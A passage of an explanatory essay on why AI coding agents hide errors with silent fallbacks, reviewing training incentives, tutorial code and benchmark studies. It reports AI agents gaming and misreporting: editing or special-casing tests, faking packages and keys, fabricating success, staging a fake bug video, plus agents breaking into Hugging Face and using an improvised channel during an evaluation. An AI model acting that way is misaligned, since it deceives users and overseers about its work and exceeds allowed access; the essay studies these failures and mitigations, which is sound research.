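Companies that run coding tools can also judge code by what users do with it. The technology executive Jamie Twiss argues that because users accept code that runs, training on their acceptance teaches models to avoid visible failures. Unlike paid raters, users have not been asked to assess the code, and one who has a deadline and sees a working page may never look further.

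The clearest account of such training comes from Cursor, the company behind the coding tool of that name. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

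0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If adding a handler raises the chance of acceptance from 30% to 35%, the average reward doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. But programmers normally press Tab before running the code, so this reward measures whether the code looks right, and Twiss's argument in its usual form doesn't apply. Training on Tab presses would encourage handlers only if programmers like the look of them, and a programmer writing the next line may well find an unexpected `try` block annoying.

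GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A preference for short suggestions works against extra error handlers. GitHub then began to also measure how many accepted characters stay in the code, which rewards every line of a handler that the user doesn't bother to delete.

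During the RL stage of that model's training, GitHub rewarded suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early version learned to write longer completions with too many comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. Comments and needless error handlers both make code look more thorough without changing what it does in normal use. The episode shows that grading for loosely defined helpfulness can train a model to pad its code, though GitHub doesn't mention any padding with error handlers.

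User behaviour can also influence a model without being part of its reward. GitHub trained a related model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, using RL with a large reasoning model as the grader. It then tried the best candidates on a small share of real requests. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and released none of them. The version it released in November raised the acceptance rate by 26.5%. Choosing candidates this way favours whatever makes users accept more code, including habits the grader neither rewarded nor penalised.

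Agents are a better test than single edits, which leave little room for a silent fallback to do harm. Cursor now trains its own agent model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards. A new checkpoint can reach users every five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

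Composer learned to exploit this training twice. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A silent fallback would also keep a likely failure out of the score, though Jackson and colleagues don't report seeing one.

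They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is true of broken tool calls, which users notice at once, but much less true of hidden errors. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a shop whose code mistakenly charges nothing for some items may not discover the fault until the end of the month. A crash in the first minute is very likely to bring a dissatisfied message.

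The same signal could discourage fallbacks when users read their code. Developers who complain about needless handlers presumably delete them and tell the agent to stop, and both responses would count against the handlers. The overall effect depends on which users' behaviour a company collects. Sawers (2026) reports that GitHub decided to train on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of individual Copilot users unless they opt out, while excluding business and enterprise customers. Many of the excluded customers work in teams that review each other's code, so their absence could make the data more favourable to fallbacks. However, GitHub has announced only a general plan to train on this data and hasn't said that it will use acceptance as a reward.

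Even Cursor trains only partly on users' responses. For Composer 2.5, it also has an agent delete a feature from a well-tested project, then rewards the model for rebuilding the feature so that the tests pass. If Composer writes silent fallbacks, either the user responses or the test-based rewards could be responsible.

Live feedback is also unlikely to have caused the complaints developers made in the autumn of 2025. In September of that year, Jain wrote that most other companies trained on fixed datasets or used paid raters, and Goedecke's complaint that month was about OpenAI's Codex. If human approval taught those earlier models to hide errors, it probably did so through paid raters and the reward models trained on their choices.

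## What models pick up from tutorials and public code

Models most likely first learn to write fallbacks in pretraining, because programmers have published a lot of code that catches an error and continues.

For each token, the training program penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that at a certain point, a share q of the programs in the training data continue with `try`. If the model gives `try` a probability of p there, its average penalty (treating all other tokens as one alternative) is

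−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This penalty is lowest when p = q. If 20% of programs open a `try` block at that point, a well-trained base model will open one in about 20% of its attempts. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the block is a good idea.

Models copy faults in the same way. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), models completed one line of code in each of 546 places prone to bugs. They were about as likely to write a buggy line as a correct one, and some of the buggy lines were mistakes they had memorised. The experiment covered bugs in general, not exception handlers, and a single line leaves little room for a fallback.

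### Code that has to run on any computer

The author of a tutorial doesn't know what database, files or passwords the reader has, but the example has to run anyway. A lesson on fetching prices from a web service might look like this:

```python
API_KEY = "your-api-key"
SAMPLE_PRICES = {"mug": 12, "lamp": 22}

def get_price(item_id):
    try:
        return fetch_price(item_id, API_KEY)
    except Exception as e:
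        print(f"Error: {e}")
        return SAMPLE_PRICES[item_id]
```

The dummy key doesn't work, so the program prints an error and uses the sample prices. This is harmless in a lesson because the reader sees the error and knows the prices are invented. In a real shop, customers may end up paying the invented prices because nobody is watching the console.

Even material that warns against hiding errors can teach the pattern. *Exception Miner* (Souza, Alves and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds bad exception handling, but it explains `try` and `except` with a program that divides 10 by 0, prints "Error occurred" and carries on. Datadog's *no silent exception*, a rule for an automatic code checker, forbids catching every exception and doing nothing. Its example of acceptable code catches a division by zero, prints the error and continues without giving the result variable a value.

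Tutorials also contain good advice. In *An Introduction to Python Exceptions*, Van de Klundert calls it bad practice to catch all exceptions at once, but also teaches `try`, `except` and `pass`, which together let a program continue after an error. A model trained on such pages could learn to repeat the warning when it explains code but use the pattern when it writes code. That would fit the report that models can often find and fix needless handlers when told to review their changes.

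Imitation explains placeholders better than rewards do. A model gets no reward for a dummy key when the test needs a real one, and a rater can see that the key is fake, but dummy keys are normal in examples written for strangers. Imitation also explains why models leave out input checks while adding error handlers. People who write tutorials choose the inputs themselves, so they don't need to check them. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 programs written by seven models and noted that the code often lacked basic input validation. They included only programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, so their sample can't show how common the omission is in AI code generally.

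Agents may have learned from question-and-answer sites to add a handler after seeing an error. A typical question contains an error message, and an answer that makes the message disappear can satisfy the asker even if the fault remains. This is a plausible guess, but supporting it would require a count of such answers.

### How often human code hides errors

*Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions* (Kery, Le Goues and Myers, 2016) is the largest count of human-written exception handlers. It covers 12.25 million `catch` blocks in Java projects on GitHub, ranging from large open-source systems to student homework, and excludes test code. Of these blocks, 12.4% were empty, another 10% only printed the stack trace (the list of calls that led to the error), at least 10% only wrote to a log, and 5% only returned from the function. Half of the values returned were `false`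 or `null`. In all, about 37% of the handlers did no more than record the error or return.

Programmers often caught more than they needed to. The general type `Exception` made up 26% of the exceptions caught. When Kery and colleagues read 50 of these handlers, the most common situation was a program contacting a web server or a database, as the shop's price function does. Programmers' tools may explain some of the habit. Eclipse, a popular Java editor, automatically filled in a handler that printed the stack trace, and Kery and colleagues suspect that some programmers left it there.

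Rates vary widely between projects and languages. De Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, examined nine Java and seven C# projects, chosen partly for their popularity. The table gives the share of `catch` blocks in each project that fit a description, and one block can fit several:

| What the handler does | Java: range | Java: median | C#: range | C#: median |
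|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6–31.2% | 4.9% | 6.7–23.1% | 10.6% |
| Only logs or displays something | 5.1–10.0% | 7.8% | 10.0–30.8% | 13.4% |
| Returns null | 1.4–11.2% | 4.2% | 0–19.6% | 7.0% |
| Logs and returns null | 0.5–3.5% | 1.0% | 0–14.7% | 1.5% |
| Catches a general exception type | 2–34% | 18% | 46–91% | about 75% |

Java requires programmers to handle or declare certain exceptions, and C# does not. De Pádua and Shang suggest that this difference explains the last row, because Java editors name the specific exception that needs handling. Python has no such requirement either, so Java rates may be a poor guide to Python.

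Handlers that log the error and return null are the closest match in the table to the AI code that developers complain about, and they seem to be rare in well-known projects. That row leaves out handlers that return 0 or an empty list. But even if the true share were several times higher, a model that imitated these projects would let most errors propagate or handle them some other way. Models are more likely to have learned the complete pattern from tutorials and small hobby projects than from mature software.

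Training models on code written by experienced programmers might not help. In *How Developers Use Exception Handling in Java?* (2016), Asaduzzaman, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues looked for five bad practices in 274,000 projects. The most common was catching a general exception type, followed by ignoring exceptions. The most experienced developers used most of these practices more than anyone else. However, the researchers measured experience by the number of changes a developer had made, so this result may partly reflect how much code the experienced developers had written.

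Selecting mature projects might help a little. *Trends on empty exception handlers for Java open source libraries* reports that in most of the programs studied, the share of empty handlers fell between the first release and the last. But programmers often just added a comment to the empty block, which doesn't help the user. Programmers also still write empty handlers despite years of advice against them. *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026) finds that open-source Java projects largely follow good programming practice, with empty `catch` blocks as the main exception.

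Some of these handlers are justified. *Challenging Analytical Knowledge On Exception-Handling*, which covers 32 Java applications, describes very good uses for both empty and general handlers.

Much less is known about Python, the language of many of the complaints. Souza and colleagues found 924 cases of bad exception handling in the Python code of 11 projects, compared with 4,859 in the Java code. But 760 of the Python cases came from one project, Airbyte, and the counts can't be converted to rates without the total number of handlers. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) shows that exceptions are not rare in Python. When the test suites of 25 Python systems ran, 21.4% of the methods they called raised an exception at least once. The median method in this group raised an exception in one call out of ten. It would therefore be reasonable for a model trained on Python code to predict exceptions,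 though most of the methods that raised them did so infrequently.

### How imitation could exceed the human rate

If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, it should hide errors about as often as people do. Parris found more swallowed exceptions in AI files than in human ones, so imitation alone doesn't explain the difference.

The wording of a request could be part of the reason a model writes handlers more often than they appear in its training data overall. A base model writes them about as often as they occur in the kind of text it appears to be continuing, and a short request for a price function looks more like the start of a tutorial than a page from a large project. In an invented example, tutorials make up 10% of the training data and include a handler in 60% of such functions, while other code includes a handler in 15% of them. The overall rate in the training data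 is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 19.5%. If the request makes a tutorial 70% likely, the model's rate becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 46.5%, with no change in the training data.

This explanation works less well for agents in existing projects, where the surrounding code shows what is normal. Kery and colleagues found that handlers were on average 65% similar within a file, 18% within a project and 7% between projects. A model that had learned this pattern should copy the local style and add few handlers to a project that has few. But Karpathy complained that agents kept adding handlers to nanochat although he didn't want them.

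Developers can also shift the rate by lowering the sampling temperature, T. Sampling raises the odds of each token to the power 1/T before picking one. With two options, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises a 60% chance of writing `try` to 69% but cuts a 20% chance to 6%. A lower temperature therefore adds handlers only where they were already the usual choice.

Supervised fine-tuning is the best-documented way in which the data could have changed. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, describe three methods of producing requests and answers for it, all of which use a language model:

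| Method | Where developers used it | What the model does | How it might add handlers (a guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Code Alpaca | Expands a few human-written requests into many requests with answers | The answers carry over the older model's habits |
| Evol-Instruct | WizardCoder | Rewrites simple requests into more complex ones | "Handle all errors" is an easy way to make a task more complex |
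| OSS-Instruct | Magicoder, StarCoder2-instruct | Reads real open-source code and writes a matching request | It may add few, because the material starts from human code |

A model that copies an older model's answers inherits its rate of handlers. The rate rises from one model to the next only if something favours answers with handlers. Suppose the rate starts at 19%, roughly the share of human files with swallowed exceptions in Parris's comparison, and each new model learns only from selected answers by the previous one. If developers keep answers with a handler 1.2 times as often as answers without one, the odds of a handler rise by a factor of 1.2 each round. The rate becomes 22% after one round, 25% after two and 29% after three, which is about the rate Parris found in AI files.

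The factor of 1.2 is invented, but a small bias is enough. That bias could come from keeping only the answers that pass tests or that people like, so a model could learn the habit by imitation even though tests or raters had caused it.

Changes to the pretraining data are more speculative. A company might filter for code with educational value, or have a model write textbook-style lessons and exercises. Both would give the new model more short, self-contained examples, and probably more sample data and printed errors. They could also give it more warnings against catching every exception. To show which effect is larger, someone would have to count exception handlers before and after the filtering, and the training recipes for the leading commercial models are not public.

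AI-written code could also end up in the training data. GitHub has plenty of it, though that doesn't show that companies train on it. Suppose 30% of the training code were AI-written and hid errors 28% of the time, the AI rate, while the rest hid them 19% of the time, the human rate. The average would be 21.7%. A model that imitated this mixture would hide errors more often than people do but less often than the older models. Training on AI-written code can therefore help the problem persist, but it can't by itself make each generation of models worse than the last.

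### Earlier models and base models

An early study of ChatGPT suggests that the habit has grown since 2023. *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's exception handling was incomplete in 81 of 92 programming tasks, and that it overused `try` and `catch` in only 5. By the autumn of 2025, developers were complaining mainly about overuse. These are hard to compare because the study used its own tasks and definitions, and the complaints don't give a rate. But if the change is real, old public code can't explain it, since that code was available for training the earlier model too. Either the data mix changed or a later stage of training did. ChatGPT had already been through preference training by then, so the low rate of overuse in the study is weak evidence against the idea that preference training inevitably produces too many handlers.

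Base models offer a more direct test, because they have had no preference training or RL. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared four small ones (CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder2-7B and two versions of DeepSeek-Coder) and GPT-4 with human programmers on 230 Python tasks from real open-source projects. Each model attempted every task ten times. The researchers kept the programs that passed all the tests, merged identical ones, and removed 286 that they found to be wrong despite passing. After further checks, 1,179 programs remained, and three experienced programmers compared them line by line with the human solutions.

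The models' code differed from human code mainly in formatting and in the choice of statements and expressions. Fault tolerance was one of the five categories of difference, but not one of the main ones. Overall, Wang and colleagues found the models' code about as robust as human code. They also found that the five models had broadly similar styles, although only GPT-4 had gone through further training.

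If base models wrote far more handlers than people, it would probably have shown up here, so this is some evidence against pretraining as the cause of the excess. The evidence is indirect, because how robust code is and how many handlers it has are not the same. The base models were also small, with at most 7 billion weights, and the comparison excluded code that failed the tests.

Chang and colleagues compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one example, the tuned model added extra conditional branches that made the program fail. They report that tuned models commonly add unnecessary surrounding code. An unneeded branch is similar to an unneeded exception handler, and it suggests that a model can start to pad its code before anyone trains it on tests.

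They also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with Magicoder's method and evaluated it at several points during training. The model became better at following instructions and generally worse at filling a gap in existing code. No tests or raters graded the model during this training, so any increase in error handlers would have to come from imitating the fine-tuning data. However, they measured whether the code worked and how closely it followed the task, not how it handled errors.

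The most informative missing evidence is a comparison of how often a base model and the finished model hide errors on the same tasks. Such a comparison is hard to find in published research, though one may exist. If the two rates were equal, tests and raters could have added little to the habit. If the base model instead hid errors about as often as human programmers do, the cause would lie in later training. A high rate in a recent base model would be harder to interpret, because its pretraining data may include code by older models that had already learned this habit from their own tests or raters.

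## How agents behave when they are stuck

The remaining explanation is that the agent writes a fallback when it can't do what the user asked, because the fallback lets it hand over something anyway.

Suppose an agent runs the shop's price function and gets the error "no such table: product". It can list the tables and correct the name, report the problem, ask the user where the prices are, or return 0 and say the function works. If the name contains a typo, the agent should correct it. If the database has no prices at all, the only honest choices are to report the problem or ask the user. The stuck-agent explanation predicts that many agents will hide the error instead.

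Agents usually notice reported errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials with faults put into the agents' tools. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. An agent that wraps a failing query in a fallback has therefore probably seen the failure. The fallback then hides the error, so the next agent to work on the project is more likely to miss it.

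The explanation predicts fallbacks after errors and on impossible tasks, but not a `try` block around code that works the first time. It therefore can't account for the handlers Karpathy complained about, which guard against exceptions that almost never happen.

### A column that does not exist

The best-known example is a test that Twiss published in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. A program refers to a column that does not exist in its data, so no change to the code can produce the right answer. Older models pointed this out. GPT-5 instead computed a value from the row index, which gives each row's position in the table. The program ran, but its results had nothing to do with the missing data.

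This silent fallback fits the stuck-agent explanation well, because the model had no correct program to write.

But the test used only one task and a few trials. GPT-5 may have interpreted the request as referring to the row index, which would make its answer a bad guess rather than a cover-up. The older models also differ from GPT-5 in every stage of their training, so the comparison can't show which stage changed the behaviour. Twiss attributes the behaviour to training on whether users accepted code, but RL on tests would explain the result equally well.

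### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied impossible tasks on a much larger scale. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected value, so that a test might require 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed had cheated.

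GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench's real bug reports and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often a function had run so it could return two different answers for the same input. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text.

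These tricks hide a conflict from the user, but most aren't fallbacks. The agent can often write a correct program and is stuck only because that program fails a test. ImpossibleBench therefore measures how far a model will go to pass tests, which is only part of the behavior a developer sees when an agent can't reach a database.

A student report from Uppsala University, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), comes closer. Matter gave agents projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. In one project, the package was on a company server that the agent couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests. Matter built a simple agent and ran it with two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. Without any special instructions, both models made the tests pass in all 16 of their runs.

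The same agents succeeded in setting up a third project, which had a legitimate solution, in every run. In a separate experiment with SetupX, an existing agent for installing software, Matter removed parts from three real projects. SetupX found the correct parts in public sources all three times. In a fourth project, the tests needed a secret key that was not available anywhere. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match. The stuck-agent explanation predicts that agents will use an honest route when there is one and fabricate when there isn't.

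Matter also gave SetupX an explicit rule against replacing missing packages. SetupX still replaced them in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one log, the model recalled the rule twice, then decided that writing the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". The model had therefore not overlooked the rule, though the log doesn't prove what caused the decision.

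Matter graded the runs by whether the tests passed, not by what the agents told the user. The agents may therefore have disclosed some of the fake packages rather than substituting them silently.

### Before or after the error

If being stuck causes cover-ups, they should begin once the agent is in trouble. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each run, human annotators marked the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered.

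The agent fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after that point. More often, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, repeated the same approach, or ran checks that could no longer help.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication results from failure rather than causing it. The order of events supports this, but that order follows partly from how they define the point of no recovery. An agent that starts to fake a result usually stops looking for a real one, so the annotators would tend to place that point around when the faking began.

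*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) examined 55 cheating runs by three Claude 5.5 models on one-off tasks from ImpossibleBench. In every run, the model added a special case to its code to satisfy the altered test, and in 16 of them it did so before running any tests. A longer series of failed tests didn't make cheating more likely either. If one picks a cheating run and a non-cheating run at random, the chance that the cheating run had the longer series of failures is about 52%, close to the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

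This counts against the idea that agents make honest attempts until they give up. It is compatible with a simpler version of the stuck-agent explanation, because the models could read the test file before running anything and may have detected from the start that the contradiction would make an honest solution fail.

The timing of a fallback is therefore weaker evidence of its cause than it first appears. Suppose an agent reads the shop's settings, notices that the password for the exchange-rate service is missing, and includes a default rate of 1 in its first draft. The agent writes this fallback before any error occurs, but it does so because the password is missing. To classify the fallback correctly, a reviewer needs to know what the agent had read as well as what it had run. If nothing obstructs a lookup, a handler around it would still need another explanation.

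### Hard tasks and impossible tasks

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on their SWE-bench tasks when the original version of the task was easy. They suggest that this is because a hard task takes longer to understand, even for an agent that is only trying to pass the tests.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) separates difficulty from impossibility more clearly. All 18 problems came from the "hard" part of LiveCodeBench. Nine had faulty checkers, which rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data, and nine had correct ones. Eight models from 2026 hardcoded answers or edited the test files in 23.6% of attempts on the problems with faulty checkers. The rate was close to zero on the other problems, so the models cheated because the checkers blocked honest solutions, not because of difficulty alone.

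The 23.6% is higher than it would be for a typical model, because Gomez left out six models that had cheated too rarely in a first round. Those six models' low rates also show that being stuck doesn't affect all models equally.

An incident at OpenAI suggests that difficulty can still matter. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents looked for ways around tasks they couldn't complete and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Gomez's summary of OpenAI's findings, tasks that no model had previously solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised. But some tasks were impossible as configured, so the 93% figure combines the effects of difficulty and impossibility.

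Kevin's wrapped kernels also appeared on tasks that were too hard for the model. Because this happened during training, it shows how a model can learn to cover up failure but doesn't explain what makes a finished model do it.

### When an agent has a way to stop

An agent may cover up a failure because it hasn't been told that stopping is acceptable. Several researchers have tested this by giving agents an explicit option to stop.

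Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The rates may have fallen partly because asking for help ended the run, so the agent had no further chance to cheat.

Gomez tested a tool that let agents report a problem and then carry on. The tool alone lowered the cheating rate from 23.6% to 15.0%, a written policy against cheating lowered it to 9.7%, and the two together lowered it to 5.3%. The agents solved about as many tasks as before, so they weren't using the tool to avoid work. They almost never cheated in runs where they reported a problem.

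Matter tried similar measures on the missing packages. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests, which on these projects means that the agent had cheated:

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
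| That policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction to stop and explain what is missing, with a ban on replacements | 3 | 0 |
| That instruction, the reporting tool and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model ever used the reporting tool when it came without a policy. A way to report is evidently not enough if the agent doesn't treat its substitute as something to report. Qwen needed both a rule that named the forbidden behaviour and a clear way to end the run. When it had only the instruction to stop and explain, it mostly stopped faking packages, cheating in 3 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the step limit.

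The samples are small, and Matter tested only two models on two impossible projects, but the large differences, such as 16 against 0, are far too big to be chance. They also suggest that covering up is not a fixed behavior, since an instruction can remove it without changing the model's weights.

Requiring agents to tie their claims to evidence can have a similar effect on what they report. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had already failed. Under this requirement, the models made substantially fewer false reports and remained useful in most cases.

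### Pressure to finish

Pressure on an agent can come from time limits, high stakes, or instructions that repeatedly mention the tests. There is little evidence that time limits matter. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and 3% of the agents' final reports gave the limit as a reason for stopping.

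Ghosh tested the effect of higher stakes in a small pilot with Qwen3.5-4B. In half of 12 runs on impossible tasks, the prompt warned that answering "not done" would block a release. The model claimed to be done in two runs with the warning and two without it, and each time it disclosed what it had done. When an earlier version of the prompt told the model to say if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. There were too few runs to rule out an effect of pressure, but that instruction made a more visible difference than the warning.

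In ImpossibleBench, letting models submit several times, with feedback after each failure, modestly raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 33% to 38%.

Emphasis on passing tests may have a larger effect. Matter gave Repo2Run, another installation agent, both the reporting tool and the instruction to stop and explain, but 13 of 16 runs still ended with a fake setup. After every step, Repo2Run normally reminds the model to pass the tests. Matter then removed that reminder and replaced the main prompt with one that put less weight on the tests. Fake setups fell to 0, and all 16 runs ended with a report. The new prompt may have differed in other ways, so the reduced emphasis on tests may not explain the whole change.

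A milder change of wording made no difference. Matter asked agents either to make the tests pass or to report whether they passed, and the agents fabricated the package in all 24 runs under both wordings. They had no rule against fabricating the package and no reporting tool.

Users can also apply pressure by rejecting answers. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several changes that couldn't be responsible, and Luu rejected each one. Codex then named a plausible change and, when asked for proof, produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. Luu later found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the bug. One anecdote can't show that the rejections caused the fabrication, but each rejection left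 Codex with fewer acceptable answers.

### Whether agents admit what they did

Ghosh found that agents rarely mention that they have cheated until asked about their work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 special cases while working. When Ghosh later asked the models for a final report on what they had changed and anything the user should know, they admitted to cheating in all 55 runs where it had occurred, including three by Haiku 5.5.

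This makes deliberate deception a poor explanation for these cases. Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no visible text during the task, so their silence may have been ordinary terseness. But the request for "anything they should know" practically invited a confession. A developer who reads only the finished code would still not find out.

Other agents do write reports, but many leave out the failure. In *Multi-step SWE*, two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, while no other model did so in more than 37%. Some of these omissions are probably honest mistakes. The agents often stopped when their own tests passed, and an agent that has misread the instructions will write tests that confirm its misreading. A false claim of completion is therefore much weaker evidence of a cover-up than a fake package.

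### A separate cause or a gap in training

Being stuck may itself cause agents to write silent fallbacks. An agent that has learned to follow instructions tries to complete the request, and when it is stuck, a substitute is the closest it can get. The strongest evidence for this is that the same model fakes a package when it can't install it, but installs it properly when it can.

Some substitutes also seem unlikely to earn a reward. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they lack information, describes a case in which Claude reasoned explicitly that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. An empty result is a poor way to try to pass a test, so this looks more like a tendency to submit something whatever happens.

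The other explanation is that training created this tendency by never rewarding models for saying "I could not do this". A pass-or-fail test gives 0 to an honest report of failure, so even an empty result with a tiny chance of passing scores higher on average. Evaluations often have the same flaw. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), common benchmarks for tool use give the same score to a made-up result and a truthful report of failure if both lead to a wrong answer.

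Adding some impossible tasks to the training could reverse the incentive. Suppose an honest report earns 1 on an impossible task and 0 on a possible one. A cover-up earns 0 on an impossible task and passes with probability q on a possible one. If a share u of the tasks on which the agent gets stuck are truly impossible, then

average reward for reporting = u

average reward for covering up = (1 − u)q

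Reporting has a higher expected reward than covering up when u is greater than q/(1 + q). If q is 0.3, the threshold is about 23%. If no training task is impossible, u is 0, and covering up has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of passing.

A small share of impossible tasks in the training set is enough to cross that threshold. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent gets stuck on all of those and a fifth of the rest, then u is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or 36%. These numbers are invented, but an experiment with mathematics problems found a similar effect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that standard RL could reduce models' refusals to answer unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Including 10% unanswerable problems in the training largely restored the refusals and only slightly reduced accuracy on the other problems.

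This is the most direct evidence for the training explanation, because Shi and colleagues changed the training and observed the result. But they studied mathematical answers, and a coding agent has more ways to investigate a problem before it gives up.

Differences between models also show that the obstacle alone can't explain how agents respond. On the one-off tasks in Ghosh's baseline runs, Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 43% of attempts, Opus 5.5 in 5.6% and Haiku 5.5 in 3.3%, though all three faced the same kind of obstacle. OpenAI's own analysis of the Hugging Face incident, as Gomez quotes it, lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns. The company proposes training graders to reward agents that identify a broken task and stop safely.

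The training explanation is the better supported of the two. On this account, an obstacle triggers the response, and training explains why the model responds that way. But the explanation doesn't identify unit tests as the specific cause. A model would learn the same behavior from raters who always prefer an attempt to an admission of failure, or from demonstrations in which every task succeeds. In their experiment, Shi and colleagues corrected the behavior by changing the problems and kept using RL.

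## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations for silent fallbacks predict different results for five observations researchers could make. In the table, "Rewards from tests" refers to the explanation that models learned to write fallbacks as a habit from those rewards, rather than writing them to seek reward.

| Observation | Rewards from tests | Reward-seeking | Human ratings | Imitation | Stuck agent |
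|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the base model | Near the human rate | Near the human rate | Near the human rate | High, if the habit comes from pretraining | Low, unless something blocks the task |
| Stage at which the rate jumps | RL on tests | RL with any grader | Preference training | Pretraining or supervised fine-tuning | Any stage that never rewards admitting failure |
| Adding tests that require errors to surface | Prevents a rise that ordinary tests cause | Lowers the rate once the model works out what the tests want | Lowers a rate that ordinary tests leave unchanged | Lowers a rate that ordinary tests leave unchanged | Little change on impossible tasks |
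| Harder tasks | A larger rise when the model trains on tasks it mostly fails | No clear prediction | More fallbacks where an honest program fails in front of the rater | Little change | Many more, above all on impossible tasks |
| Telling the model that nobody will run the code | Little change | Fewer, if the model thinks that tests are its grader | Little change | Little change | Fewer, because nothing has to appear to work |

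If training with ordinary tests raises the rate of silent fallbacks above its starting level, those tests are a cause. A drop after training with tests that require errors to surface would not show this, because such tests could reduce the rate even if the model learned the habit from tutorials.

The easiest check is to tell the model that nobody will run the code, but it is a weak one. The model may treat the request as one for a textbook example and add sample data. It may also treat the prompt as a test, as GPT-5.5 seemed to do when Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt.

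Researchers could improve the check by also varying whether the prompt says anyone will read the code. If a model writes fallbacks to get past tests, how often it writes them should depend mainly on the statement about running the code. If it writes them to impress a reader, the frequency should depend mainly on the statement about reading the code. If it writes them out of habit, neither statement should have an effect.

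### Counting fallbacks at every stage of an open model

Companies release their commercial models only in finished form, but several developers of open models publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) release includes checkpoints from every stage and all the training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model with 16 billion weights. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists publicly downloadable checkpoints for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the related Tülu 3.

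Most of these models use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training without a separate reward model.

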